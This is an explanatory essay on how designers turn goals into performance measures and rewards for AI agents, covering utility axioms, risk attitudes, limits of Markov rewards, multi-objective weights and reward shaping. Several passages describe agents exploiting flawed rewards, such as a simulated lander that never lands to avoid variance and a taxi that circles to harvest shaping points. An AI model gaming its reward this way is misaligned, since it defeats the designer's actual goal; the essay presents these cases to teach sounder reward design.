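The worst-hour rule assumes that nothing can make up for a bad hour. That suits a fridge full of vaccines, which a few warm hours can ruin however cold the fridge is for the rest of the day, but it would be a strange way to judge an office floor. The rule also ignores everything except the worst hour, so a cleaner that keeps 6 squares clean for one hour and 10 for the other nine ties with the steady cleaner.

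Taking the square root of each hour's count is a milder way to favour steadiness. The first clean square in an hour adds 1 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.16, so the cleaner gains more from an extra clean square in a dirty hour than in a nearly clean one. Squaring the counts has the opposite effect, and the sprinter wins by 600 to 360.

Russell and Norvig ask whether a reckless life of highs and lows is better than a safe but humdrum one, and whether an economy where everyone is moderately poor is better than one where some live in plenty and others are very poor. They leave both questions to the reader. The table also applies to the second question if the ten hours are replaced by ten people, though discounting would then have no obvious meaning. Choosing a row takes more than arithmetic, and for a floor it helps to know who uses it. If different visitors come every hour, the next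 group doesn't benefit from the spotless floor the last group had.

### Preferences over chances

A reckless life is both uneven and risky, but a life can be risky without being uneven. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a cleaner keeps 10 squares clean all day or only 2. Every run is steady, and the expected total is 60, but the owner may still prefer a cleaner that is sure to keep 6 clean.

The usual argument for scoring chances by an expected value comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In plain words, the four conditions are:

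- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Your preference between A and B stays the same if each becomes part of a gamble with the same chance of the same third outcome.

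*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with a choice between two coins that are weighted the same way. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. The first coin gives you an apple on heads, the second gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. You should prefer to flip the first coin, because the chocolate is equally likely either way.

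Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function represents them, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and a trip to Bangkok seems exactly as good to you as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. You can choose the scale and zero point freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but your preferences fix the relative spacing. Someone else might need only a one-quarter chance of Cardiff to give up Bangkok, and their utility function would have different spacing, but they would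 be no less rational.

Each condition has critics. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, asking how anyone could value a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A designer who gives every history a number has already assumed that such comparisons are possible. If your preferences are not transitive, you could pay a small sum for each of a series of swaps and end up with what you started with. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

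### Guarding against bad outcomes

An agent that maximises expected utility need not maximise expected money or expected clean squares. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected score, 5.5 points. But if utility is the square root of the points, the safe policy has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. A utility function that flattens out like this is called concave, and it makes an agent risk-averse.

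A worst-case rule also chooses the safe policy, since 5 is better than 0. But it would still choose that policy if the gamble had a 99.9% chance of yielding 11, which violates continuity. It would also be indifferent between a 50% chance of 11 points and a 50% chance of 5, because the worst outcome of each is 0 points. These flaws seem to outweigh the benefit of caution, unless the worst outcome is so bad that the others hardly matter.

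Some theories fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability *p*. If the weight is *p*² and each point has equal utility, the even chance of 11 is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so the safe 5 wins. A 90% chance of 11 is worth 0.81 × 11 = 8.91, which beats the safe 5. The worst-case rule, known as maximin, gives the improvement no weight unless it is certain, so Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes it as an extreme form of such weighting. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing how to arrange society without knowing their place in it would use maximin, and so would look after the worst-off.

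The encyclopedia uses two coffee drinkers to illustrate the difference between concave utility and risk weighting. Both would rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One drinker can't tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worthless to her. The other drinker enjoys every cup equally but puts a high value on a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to represent them both with a concave utility function, though only the first drinker seems to value extra coffee less.

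An example by the economist Maurice Allais shows that some common preferences don't fit any utility function. In the encyclopedia's version, a lottery has 100 tickets. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or an option that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many people switch to the $2,500. This switch violates independence, because within each choice both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100.

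One defence of the switch is that winning nothing feels worse when you have turned down a certain $2,400, so the two zero prizes are different outcomes. That may be true, but if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a preference looks inconsistent, the conditions no longer rule anything out. People who make the switch can also have trouble keeping to a plan. Suppose the organiser first announces that the ticket is 34 or lower. In both lotteries, the choice is now between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Whichever they choose, they go against what they preferred in one of the two lotteries before the announcement.

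Concave utility is usually the better first choice for a designer, because it can make an agent cautious without this inconsistency. A designer who prefers a certain total of 60 clean squares to an even chance of 100 or 20 can score each run by the square root of its total. The certain 60 then scores 7.75, which is higher than the gamble's average of 7.24.

### When a sum of rewards is enough

A performance measure can be any function of the history, but a learning agent usually receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

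Rewards can reproduce any measure that scores runs of every length, if each reward can depend on everything that has happened. At each step, the designer scores the run so far and rewards the agent with the change in score, so that the rewards add up to the final score. Calculating the change may require that full record, but reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences Markov rewards can express.

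The answer is that preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Suppose the same step is put in front of two possible histories. The condition requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. When the five conditions hold, and only then, there is a reward *r* and a discount γ such that the utility of a step followed by a history *h* is

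*u*(step, then *h*) = *r*(step) + γ(step) · *u*(*h*).

If γ is always 1, later rewards are not discounted. An agent facing an even chance of two histories must then be indifferent to which one has an extra step added at the start, even if the step delays the history it much prefers.

The worst-hour rule fails the fifth condition. If an hour with 6 clean squares comes before an hour with 10 or an hour with 8, the worst hour has 6 either way. The difference of 2 shrinks to 0, so γ would have to be 0. If the same hour comes before an hour with 5 or an hour with 3, the difference remains 2, so γ would have to be 1. No single γ works for both, so no Markov reward can express the rule. Adding the square roots of the hourly counts avoids this problem because each hour's reward depends only on that hour.

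Taking the square root of the total is different. Suppose an agent has earned nothing so far and can choose between 5 points for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. As before, it should take the 5. But if it has already earned 100 points, the safe choice gives √105, or 10.25, while the gamble averages 10.27, so it should gamble. A reward that depends only on the latest step doesn't reflect how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point. This rules out the standard concave utilities of the total. The designer may be able to find a reward that works in a particular environment, but this takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

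### A task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks of this kind by dividing an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They asked whether some reward could make every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. For example, no Markov reward captures the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

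A smaller task of theirs makes it easier to see why. An agent has two actions available in each of two states and should use each action in exactly one state. To make this concrete, suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and each has a red and a green button. It should press red in one room and green in the other, in either order. A reward function assigns a number to each button in each room:

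| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| First room | *a* | *b* |
| Second room | *c* | *d* |

The acceptable policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor.

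Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, if the designer knows the environment, constructs a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

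Adding memory to the state often solves the problem. If the state records which button the robot pressed in the first room, the designer can reward pressing the other one in the second. If the goal depends on the square root of the total reward, the agent needs to know how much it has earned so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops this approach by adding a running record, called a stock, to the state so that an agent can maximise expected utilities of its total reward. These results seem less damaging to the reward hypothesis than they first appear. They show that the designer has to decide what the reward can depend on as well as how large it should be.

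Memory doesn't help with every goal. Skalse and Abate consider the goal of always being able to return to the starting state. The agent never has to go back, only to be able to, so a record of what it did may not be enough to tell whether it met the goal. In any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. That list may be wrong in a different environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a goal of this type in all environments.

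### Changing how the rewards combine

Another approach keeps the rewards as they are and changes the rule for combining them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Bellman equation, which many learning algorithms use to estimate how good a state is by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Many other scores can also be computed one reward at a time, working back from the end of the run. For the worst hour, the agent takes the smaller of the current hour's count and the lowest count still to come. For an average, it keeps the sum and the number of steps, and divides at the end. Existing algorithms can then learn from the new score with a modified update.

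In a small grid with a penalty for each step and a reward for reaching the goal, an agent that maximised its largest discounted reward ignored the penalties and favoured short paths. An agent that maximised its smallest reward was more cautious.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method on investment, using data on 11 sectors of the US stock market from 2006 to 2021. Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, here the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. This ratio isn't a sum of per-step rewards. The new method averaged a ratio of 1.12 on the test period, compared with 0.48 for a method that rewards the agent with each step's change in the score and 0.29 for one that uses an approximation to the ratio. But each figure averages only five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively. The new method's lead over each of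 the other two is about 1.2 standard errors, so the result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

The method can't compute every score exactly. A median, for instance, can require the agent to remember an unlimited number of rewards. Even when a score is easy to compute, finding the policy that maximises it may be hard. Suppose a cleaner is scored on how steady its run is. Chance sets the first hour at 10 clean squares or none, and the cleaner then chooses 10 or none for the second. Its run is steadiest if it repeats the first hour's number, but an agent that looks only at the second hour has no reason to prefer either choice.

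Chance also makes the order of the calculations matter when a run is scored by its worst hour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a cleaner rests for the first five hours or the last five, and it keeps all 10 squares clean the rest of the time. The expected count in every hour is 5, so the worst expected hour is 5. But every run contains an hour with no clean squares, so the expected worst hour is 0. If the hourly counts are summed instead, the order makes no difference. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of this problem to future work.

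They also acknowledge that the designer must now choose the combining rule, and one of their own experiments shows how that choice can go wrong. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. It learned to descend smoothly when it maximised the ordinary discounted sum, and cautiously when it maximised its smallest reward. They then subtracted the variance of the rewards from the sum, a plausible way to encourage steady flying. The agent stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both bring unusually large rewards or penalties, which increase the variance.

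## Combining several goals: weights and exchange rates

Russell and Norvig's automated taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable. A designer who can score each of these separately still has to compare policies that do well on some and badly on others. To start with speed and safety, here are invented figures for three policies that a taxi fleet could follow over 10 million trips:

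| Policy | Minutes per trip | Serious injuries in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 |
| B | 26 | 2 |
| C | 24 | 6 |

Some comparisons need no weighing. A fourth policy that takes 27 minutes a trip and causes 3 injuries is both slower and less safe than B. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one attribute and at least as good on all the rest. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A, B and C are all on it, because switching from any one of them to another means either slower trips or more injuries.

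Discarding a dominated option is safe only if the list of attributes is complete. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes six possible designs for a crisis response centre. Others dominate two of them on the listed benefits, but the guide advises against dropping those two yet because the list leaves out cost. Likewise, the fourth taxi policy might be the only one that keeps to the speed limit.

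### Putting a price on time and injuries

One way to choose among the three policies is to express both attributes in dollars. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20. The trips under A take 5 million hours, which costs $100 million. The time costs $86.7 million under B and $80 million under C. The designer then adds a price for each serious injury, and the lowest total wins:

| Price per injury | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best |
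|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $101.0m | $88.7m | $86.0m | C |
| $5 million | $105.0m | $96.7m | $110.0m | B |
| $20 million | $120.0m | $126.7m | $200.0m | A |

Moving from A to B saves $13.3 million of time and causes one more injury, so A is best if the price of an injury is above about $13.3 million. Moving from B to C saves another $6.67 million and causes four more injuries, so C is best if the price is below about $1.67 million. B is best in between. Better data on trips and injuries would not settle the choice, because none of the policies dominates another and informed designers could choose different prices.

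Only the ratio of the two prices matters. If an hour is worth $10 instead of $20, both thresholds halve. The designer can therefore leave out the dollars and use an exchange rate between injuries and hours. A is best for someone who would not accept one more serious injury to save passengers 667,000 hours, and C is best for someone who would accept one to save 83,000 hours.

The taxi's other goals need no weight if, like Keeney's means objectives, they matter only because they serve something the measure already counts. In *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, Abbas and Cadenbach (2018) suggest asking whether the decision-maker would accept a lower profit for a better score on the goal. A firm that wants comfortable passengers only because they book again would say no. If the firm wants the taxi to obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, legality needs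 its own weight. Abbas and Cadenbach also found engineers giving separate weights to costs from different sources, although a dollar spent on repairs is worth the same as a dollar spent on fuel.

### The additive measure and the condition it needs

The taxi calculation is an example of an additive measure, the most common way to combine attributes. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write it as

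*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here *x*₁ is the option's result on the first attribute, such as 26 minutes. The function *v*₁ converts that result into a value, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and the weight *w*₁ sets how much that value counts. The weights add up to 1.

Value functions can be curved, unlike the straight lines in the taxi example, where each minute counted the same. In the Government Analysis Function's example, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To draw such a curve, an analyst asks which capacity is halfway in value between the worst and the best, then finds the midpoint of each half in the same way.

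An additive measure is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of the others, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Lecture slides by Bruda (2023) illustrate it with two options, which we can think of as airport sites. One exposes 20,000 people to noise and costs $4.6 billion, while the other exposes 70,000 and costs $4.2 billion. Both have a death rate of 0.06 per million passenger miles. If Bruda's measure prices noise at $10,000 per person, the first site is better by $100 million, because sparing 50,000 people is worth $500 million and the site costs $400 million more. It would still be better by $100 million if both sites had a death rate of 0.1.

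Two theorems make the condition useful. Wassily Leontief showed in 1947 that it is enough to check each pair of attributes against the rest, which for the taxi's five goals means checking ten pairs. Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that preferences that pass have an additive value function. (Debreu's result also requires continuity and at least three attributes that matter; with two, a stronger condition is needed.)

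A hot day can break the condition. Suppose a passenger can take a 20-minute trip for $20 or a 30-minute trip for $16. In a cool car she prefers to save the $4, but in a stifling one she would pay it to get out sooner. An additive measure has to rank the trips the same way in both cars, because the value of the temperature is the same for both trips and cancels out. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for people saying "it depends" when asked for a trade-off, and to try redefining the attributes if they do. Here the designer could replace temperature with the number of stifling minutes. If each minute of the trip counts as a loss of 30 cents, and each stifling minute as a loss of another 50 cents, the total cost in a cool car is $25 for the longer trip and $26 for the shorter one. In a stifling car the totals are $40 and $36, so the measure now matches her preferences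 in both cars.

Chance makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a taxi firm has two plans, each of which depends on a coin toss:

- The first plan brings either a good profit and no injuries, or a loss and several injuries.
- The second brings either a good profit and several injuries, or a loss and no injuries.

Each plan has an even chance of the profit and an even chance of the injuries, so an additive utility function gives both the same expected utility. A firm that could survive a loss or a scandal, but not both at once, would still prefer the second plan. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the term "additive independence" for the assumption that an additive utility function requires.

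Abbas and Cadenbach argue that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not require utility to be additive or to take any other particular form, although engineers sometimes blame utility theory for such restrictions. They recommend first combining the attributes into a single value, as if there were no uncertainty, and then applying a utility function to it. A firm could convert injuries into dollars, subtract them from profit, and take a concave function of the result, which would favour the second plan. In their example of a machining company, assessing the risks of each attribute separately could lead to absurd results. If a cautious company assumed that its attitude to delays didn't depend on how long its cutting tools last, it would in one case have to be indifferent between $615 and $515.

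### Why "twice as important" means nothing on its own

Many people would rather say that safety is twice as important as speed than put a price on an injury. To turn this into weights, a designer might give the worst option on each attribute 0 and the best 1, and then weight safety by two-thirds and speed by one-third. The result depends on which options are on the list:

| Options on the list | Range of injuries | Range of minutes | Implied price per injury | Best |
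|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 to 2 | 26 to 30 | $26.7 million | A |
| A, B and C | 1 to 6 | 24 to 30 | $8 million | B |
| A, B, C and a policy with 41 injuries and 30 minutes | 1 to 41 | 24 to 30 | $1 million | C |

The weights are the same in every row. Nobody would choose the policy added in the last row, because A dominates it. But its 41 injuries stretch the safety scale so far that the difference between 2 and 6 injuries almost disappears, and the best policy changes from B to C.

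Parnell and Trainor conclude that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition. The Government Analysis Function warns that a criterion such as safety can receive a very high weight because of its name, even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it.

Swing weighting solves this by having the designer compare particular changes. The designer imagines an option that is worst on every attribute, here 30 minutes and 6 injuries, and chooses which attribute they would most like to move from worst to best. Suppose they would rather cut injuries from 6 to 1 than cut the trip from 30 minutes to 24. The preferred change gets 100 points, and they rate the other in proportion, perhaps at 40. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.71 for safety and 0.29 for speed. Since saving six minutes on each of the 10 million trips is worth $20 million, avoiding five injuries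 is worth 2.5 times as much, which is $50 million, or $10 million per injury, and B is best.

If the list also includes the policy with 41 injuries, the designer has to weigh the same six minutes against a reduction from 41 injuries to 1. A designer who puts the same price on every injury would now rate the safety improvement at 800 points instead of 100, since it avoids eight times as many injuries. The weights change, but the price stays at $10 million and B is still best.

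Parnell and Trainor report that students say they understand swing weights and then go back to judging importance alone. They therefore have people place each attribute in a grid, with importance along one side and range of variation along the other. An attribute that is important and varies widely must get a larger weight than one that is important but varies little. The US Army used such a grid in 2005 to compare about 100 bases for possible closure. People can also use the grid to record the reasons for each weight, but it can't replace the exchange rates, because two attributes in the same box may deserve different weights. Someone still has to compare the actual improvements.

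### Working out weights from choices

A designer may find it easier to choose between two runs than to rate improvements. In the third step of their method, Shi and Knox use such choices to find the weights of a linear reward. If the designer prefers one run to another, the weighted sum of the differences in their attributes (preferred run minus the other) must be at least zero, which rules out every set of weights that would rank them the other way. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so with *n* attributes there are only *n* − 1 quantities to find.

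The taxi example has one such quantity, the price of an injury when an hour is worth $20. Suppose it lies between zero and $20 million. The designer could first ask whether to accept one more serious injury to save passengers 500,000 hours. Those hours are worth $10 million, so a yes means the price is below $10 million and a no means it is above. The next question splits the remaining range, and after four answers the range is $1.25 million wide. With more attributes, each question splits the remaining region of weights through a central point. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, and halving the permitted error adds only a few questions per attribute.

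The histories in these questions are invented, so they can be written to give exactly the comparison the method needs, without searching recorded runs for a suitable pair. The designer could have chosen among A, B and C just by judging B preferable to the other two, which puts the price between $1.67 million and $13.3 million. But a learning agent may find policies that nobody has listed, and it needs weights to compare them.

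Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Each question splits the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights fit either answer. But this also means that a mistake won't produce a contradiction. Suppose the designer's price is $8 million, but a slip on the first question puts it above $10 million. The later questions then all concern prices above $10 million, and although the designer answers each correctly, the estimate settles just above $10 million. The slip is harmless for the three taxi policies, since B is best at both prices, but it might matter for others. Repeating a few early questions at the end would catch many such errors. It would also help to check whether every later answer points towards the same edge of the range.

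### Thresholds and strict priority

Some designers prefer to set a limit on injuries and then choose the fastest policy that meets it. With a limit of two injuries, that policy is B. The designer avoids putting a price on an injury, but the rule still trades time against injuries, sometimes badly. If another policy caused one injury and took 26.01 minutes a trip, the designer would still choose B because it is faster, accepting one more serious injury to save time worth about $33,000 over 10 million trips. The limit would also exclude a policy with three injuries and 10-minute trips.

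The designer can avoid the first of these problems by using the limit only to screen out unacceptable options, then scoring the rest with a weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function suggests using minimum levels this way, but warns against making them stricter than necessary.

A limit on the average number of injuries can also make it best to choose at random. Suppose only A and C are available and the limit is an average of two injuries. C alone exceeds it, so the fleet prefers A. But if the fleet chooses at random, following C one time in five and A otherwise, it averages exactly two injuries and 28.8 minutes a trip, which is faster than A alone. The fleet therefore prefers the mixture to A even though it prefers A to C, which violates the independence condition. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out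 that no expected sum of a single reward can represent a goal of this kind. Under such a sum, a random mixture of two policies scores between them, so it is never better than both.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, ranks options by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, the fleet chooses A. It would also give up A for a policy that averaged 0.999 injuries but had three-hour trips. Strict priority therefore works better for attributes with a few clear levels, such as whether a trip was legal, than for attributes that vary continuously.

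*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes an attempt to use strict priority in training a language model to propose scientific ideas. A checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones. If an idea passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items passed. Otherwise its reward is the number of items passed on the whole list. This is meant to put the primary items first, but if each item is worth one point, an idea that passes all five primary items scores 5, while one that fails two of them and passes everything else scores 7. A weighted sum with five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have worked better, because passing all four secondary items could not make up for failing a primary one.

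That repair works because the checklist has finitely many possible results. If both attributes vary continuously, no single score can represent strict priority. Each injury rate would need its own interval of scores to cover all the trip times at that rate, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible injury rates than fractions, so not every rate can have an interval.

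### Options that no weights can select

A weighted sum can also miss options on the Pareto frontier. Replace B with a new policy, D:

| Policy | Minutes per trip | Serious injuries in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 |
| D | 29 | 5 |
| C | 24 | 6 |

D is faster than A and safer than C, so neither dominates it. Moving from A to D saves time worth $3.33 million and causes four more injuries, so D beats A only if an injury costs less than about $0.83 million. Moving from D to C saves another $16.7 million and causes one more injury, so D beats C only if an injury costs more than $16.7 million, and no price per injury makes D better than both.

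This doesn't seem much of a loss for the taxi fleet. If it used A for half its trips and C for the other half, it would average 27 minutes a trip and 3.5 injuries in total, which is better than D on both measures.

But averages are not always good enough. Suppose a survey robot can bring back 10 photographs, 10 soil samples, or 4 of each, and a sample is useful only with a photograph of where it came from. A weighted sum never selects the third option. If a photograph has weight *w* and a sample 1 − *w*, the three options score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4, and one of the first two always scores at least 5. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of 5 photographs and 5 samples, but no matched pairs on any run. The designer needs a measure that is nonlinear in the two totals, such as the smaller of them, which scores the options 0, 0 and 4. An additive measure with curved value functions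 can also work. For example, the sum of the square roots of the totals scores them 3.2, 3.2 and 4.

### The dispute over a single reward

This limitation became part of a dispute about whether intelligence needs more than one kind of reward. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from an agent maximising a single number, the reward. It acknowledged that agents often have several objectives, but said one reward could represent weighted combinations of them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. It pointed out that linear weights miss some options on the Pareto frontier and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering.

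Silver and colleagues have a good answer to the first point, because a single reward doesn't have to be a linear combination. The robot's count of matched pairs is also a single number, though the agent may need to remember its totals to calculate it. The impossibility of strict priority matters less in practice, since designers can group results into levels, and few people would accept a three-hour trip to avoid a thousandth of an injury. Vamplew and colleagues say that an agent with vector rewards can directly optimise any desired measure of utility, but if that utility is a number, the agent is still maximising a single number.

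The case for vectors is stronger when priorities change. Suppose a fleet operator has recorded time and injuries separately, and the price of an injury rises from $5 million to $20 million. The operator can recalculate the totals and switch from B to A. With only the total costs of $105 million, $96.7 million and $110 million, the operator could not tell how much of each came from injuries. Vamplew and colleagues want agents to learn good policies for many possible trade-offs in advance, so that people can review the results and select another policy without retraining. Separate scores also make a decision easier to explain, because they show what the agent gave up.

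Tracking goals separately may also help a system recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and the system may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged goods and lost production. A single reward could include a penalty for harming animals, but the total alone would not show that the situation was new.

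Separate scores can also be useful during training. When people choose which of two runs they prefer overall, their choice may mix several criteria. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that instead collects separate feedback on each objective, learns a reward model for each, and then trains a set of policies that make different trade-offs.

Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology to criticize single rewards. Animals have to satisfy hunger, thirst and many other drives, whose importance depends on the animal's condition. Hamidi and Deacon are sympathetic to this criticism but concede that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. A fixed function can combine the drives, and if their weights change with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. They think the real difficulty is that many drives have limits that an animal must not cross, like the fleet's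 limit on average injuries.

A single reward can also be inadequate when preferences over time don't meet Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) has a similar additivity condition, and if preferences fail it, the agent may need a second signal that multiplies the value of later rewards.

Vectors can represent the incomparable goals that concern Abel and colleagues. For example, the fleet can record A as 30 minutes and 1 injury and C as 24 minutes and 6 injuries without ranking them. But the taxi still has to drive in one of these two ways, and the figures alone do not determine which.

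## Why a task does not fix a single measure

The taxi fleet suggests that even a single task, as people ordinarily describe it, can fit several performance measures that favour different behaviour. This claim is stronger than Russell and Norvig's remark in *Intelligent Agents* that no single measure suits all tasks and agents. A count of clean squares, for example, is useful for judging a vacuum cleaner but not a chess program. Their remark would still hold if each task had one correct measure of its own.

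The vacuum cleaner is a simpler case. The lecture slides for *Intelligent Agents* suggest three measures for it:

- one point for each square cleaned up within a time *T*;
- one point for each clean square at each time step, minus one for each move;
- a penalty for having more than *k* dirty squares.

Here are invented figures for three cleaners, each working for 100 steps on a ten-square floor while people keep treading dirt in:

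| Cleaner | Squares cleaned | Average number clean | Moves | Steps with more than 3 dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 60 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Batch | 30 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Patrol | 40 | 8 | 60 | 0 |

The doorway cleaner stays near the entrance and repeatedly cleans the same muddy squares. The batch cleaner lets dirt build up before clearing it, and the patrol cleaner keeps going round the whole floor. Counting squares cleaned puts the doorway cleaner first. Counting clean squares and subtracting moves gives the doorway cleaner 470 points, the batch cleaner 770 and the patrol cleaner 740, so the batch cleaner wins. If *k* is 3 and a cleaner loses a point for each step above the limit, the patrol cleaner wins because it loses none.

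A designer could dismiss the count of squares cleaned as a mistake, since it rewards activity instead of a clean floor. The other two measures are sensible. An office that wants to save electricity might choose the one that penalizes moves, while a restaurant that fails its hygiene inspection with more than three dirty squares would choose the one with a limit. The instruction to keep the floor clean fits both. Someone who added details to the instruction until only one measure fitted it would be choosing the measure themselves.

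### Differences that change nothing

Some differences between measures are harmless. Doubling every score or adding five to each doesn't change the ranking of policies, just as with utility functions. Reward shaping can also be harmless, though less obviously. A taxi rewarded only on arrival may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so its designer might add rewards for getting closer to the destination.

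Suppose the taxi gains a point for each kilometre it gets closer to its destination and loses nothing for driving away. It can then earn unlimited points by going back and forth. If it also loses a point for each kilometre it gets farther away, going back and forth earns nothing overall. A taxi that starts 5 kilometres away will have earned exactly 5 extra points when it arrives, whichever route it takes.

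Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Whenever the agent goes from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. In the taxi example, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the destination. Along a run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

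[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, except the one at the end of the run. If that one is zero, or if the run is endless and discounting shrinks it to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this preserves the order of all the policies, not only which one is best.

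For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the taxi starts 2 kilometres away and moves 1 kilometre per step. If it drives straight there, it earns extra rewards of 1.1 and then 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, for a total of 2. If it first drives a kilometre the wrong way, its discounted extra rewards are −0.7, 1.08, 0.89 and 0.73, which also add up to 2.

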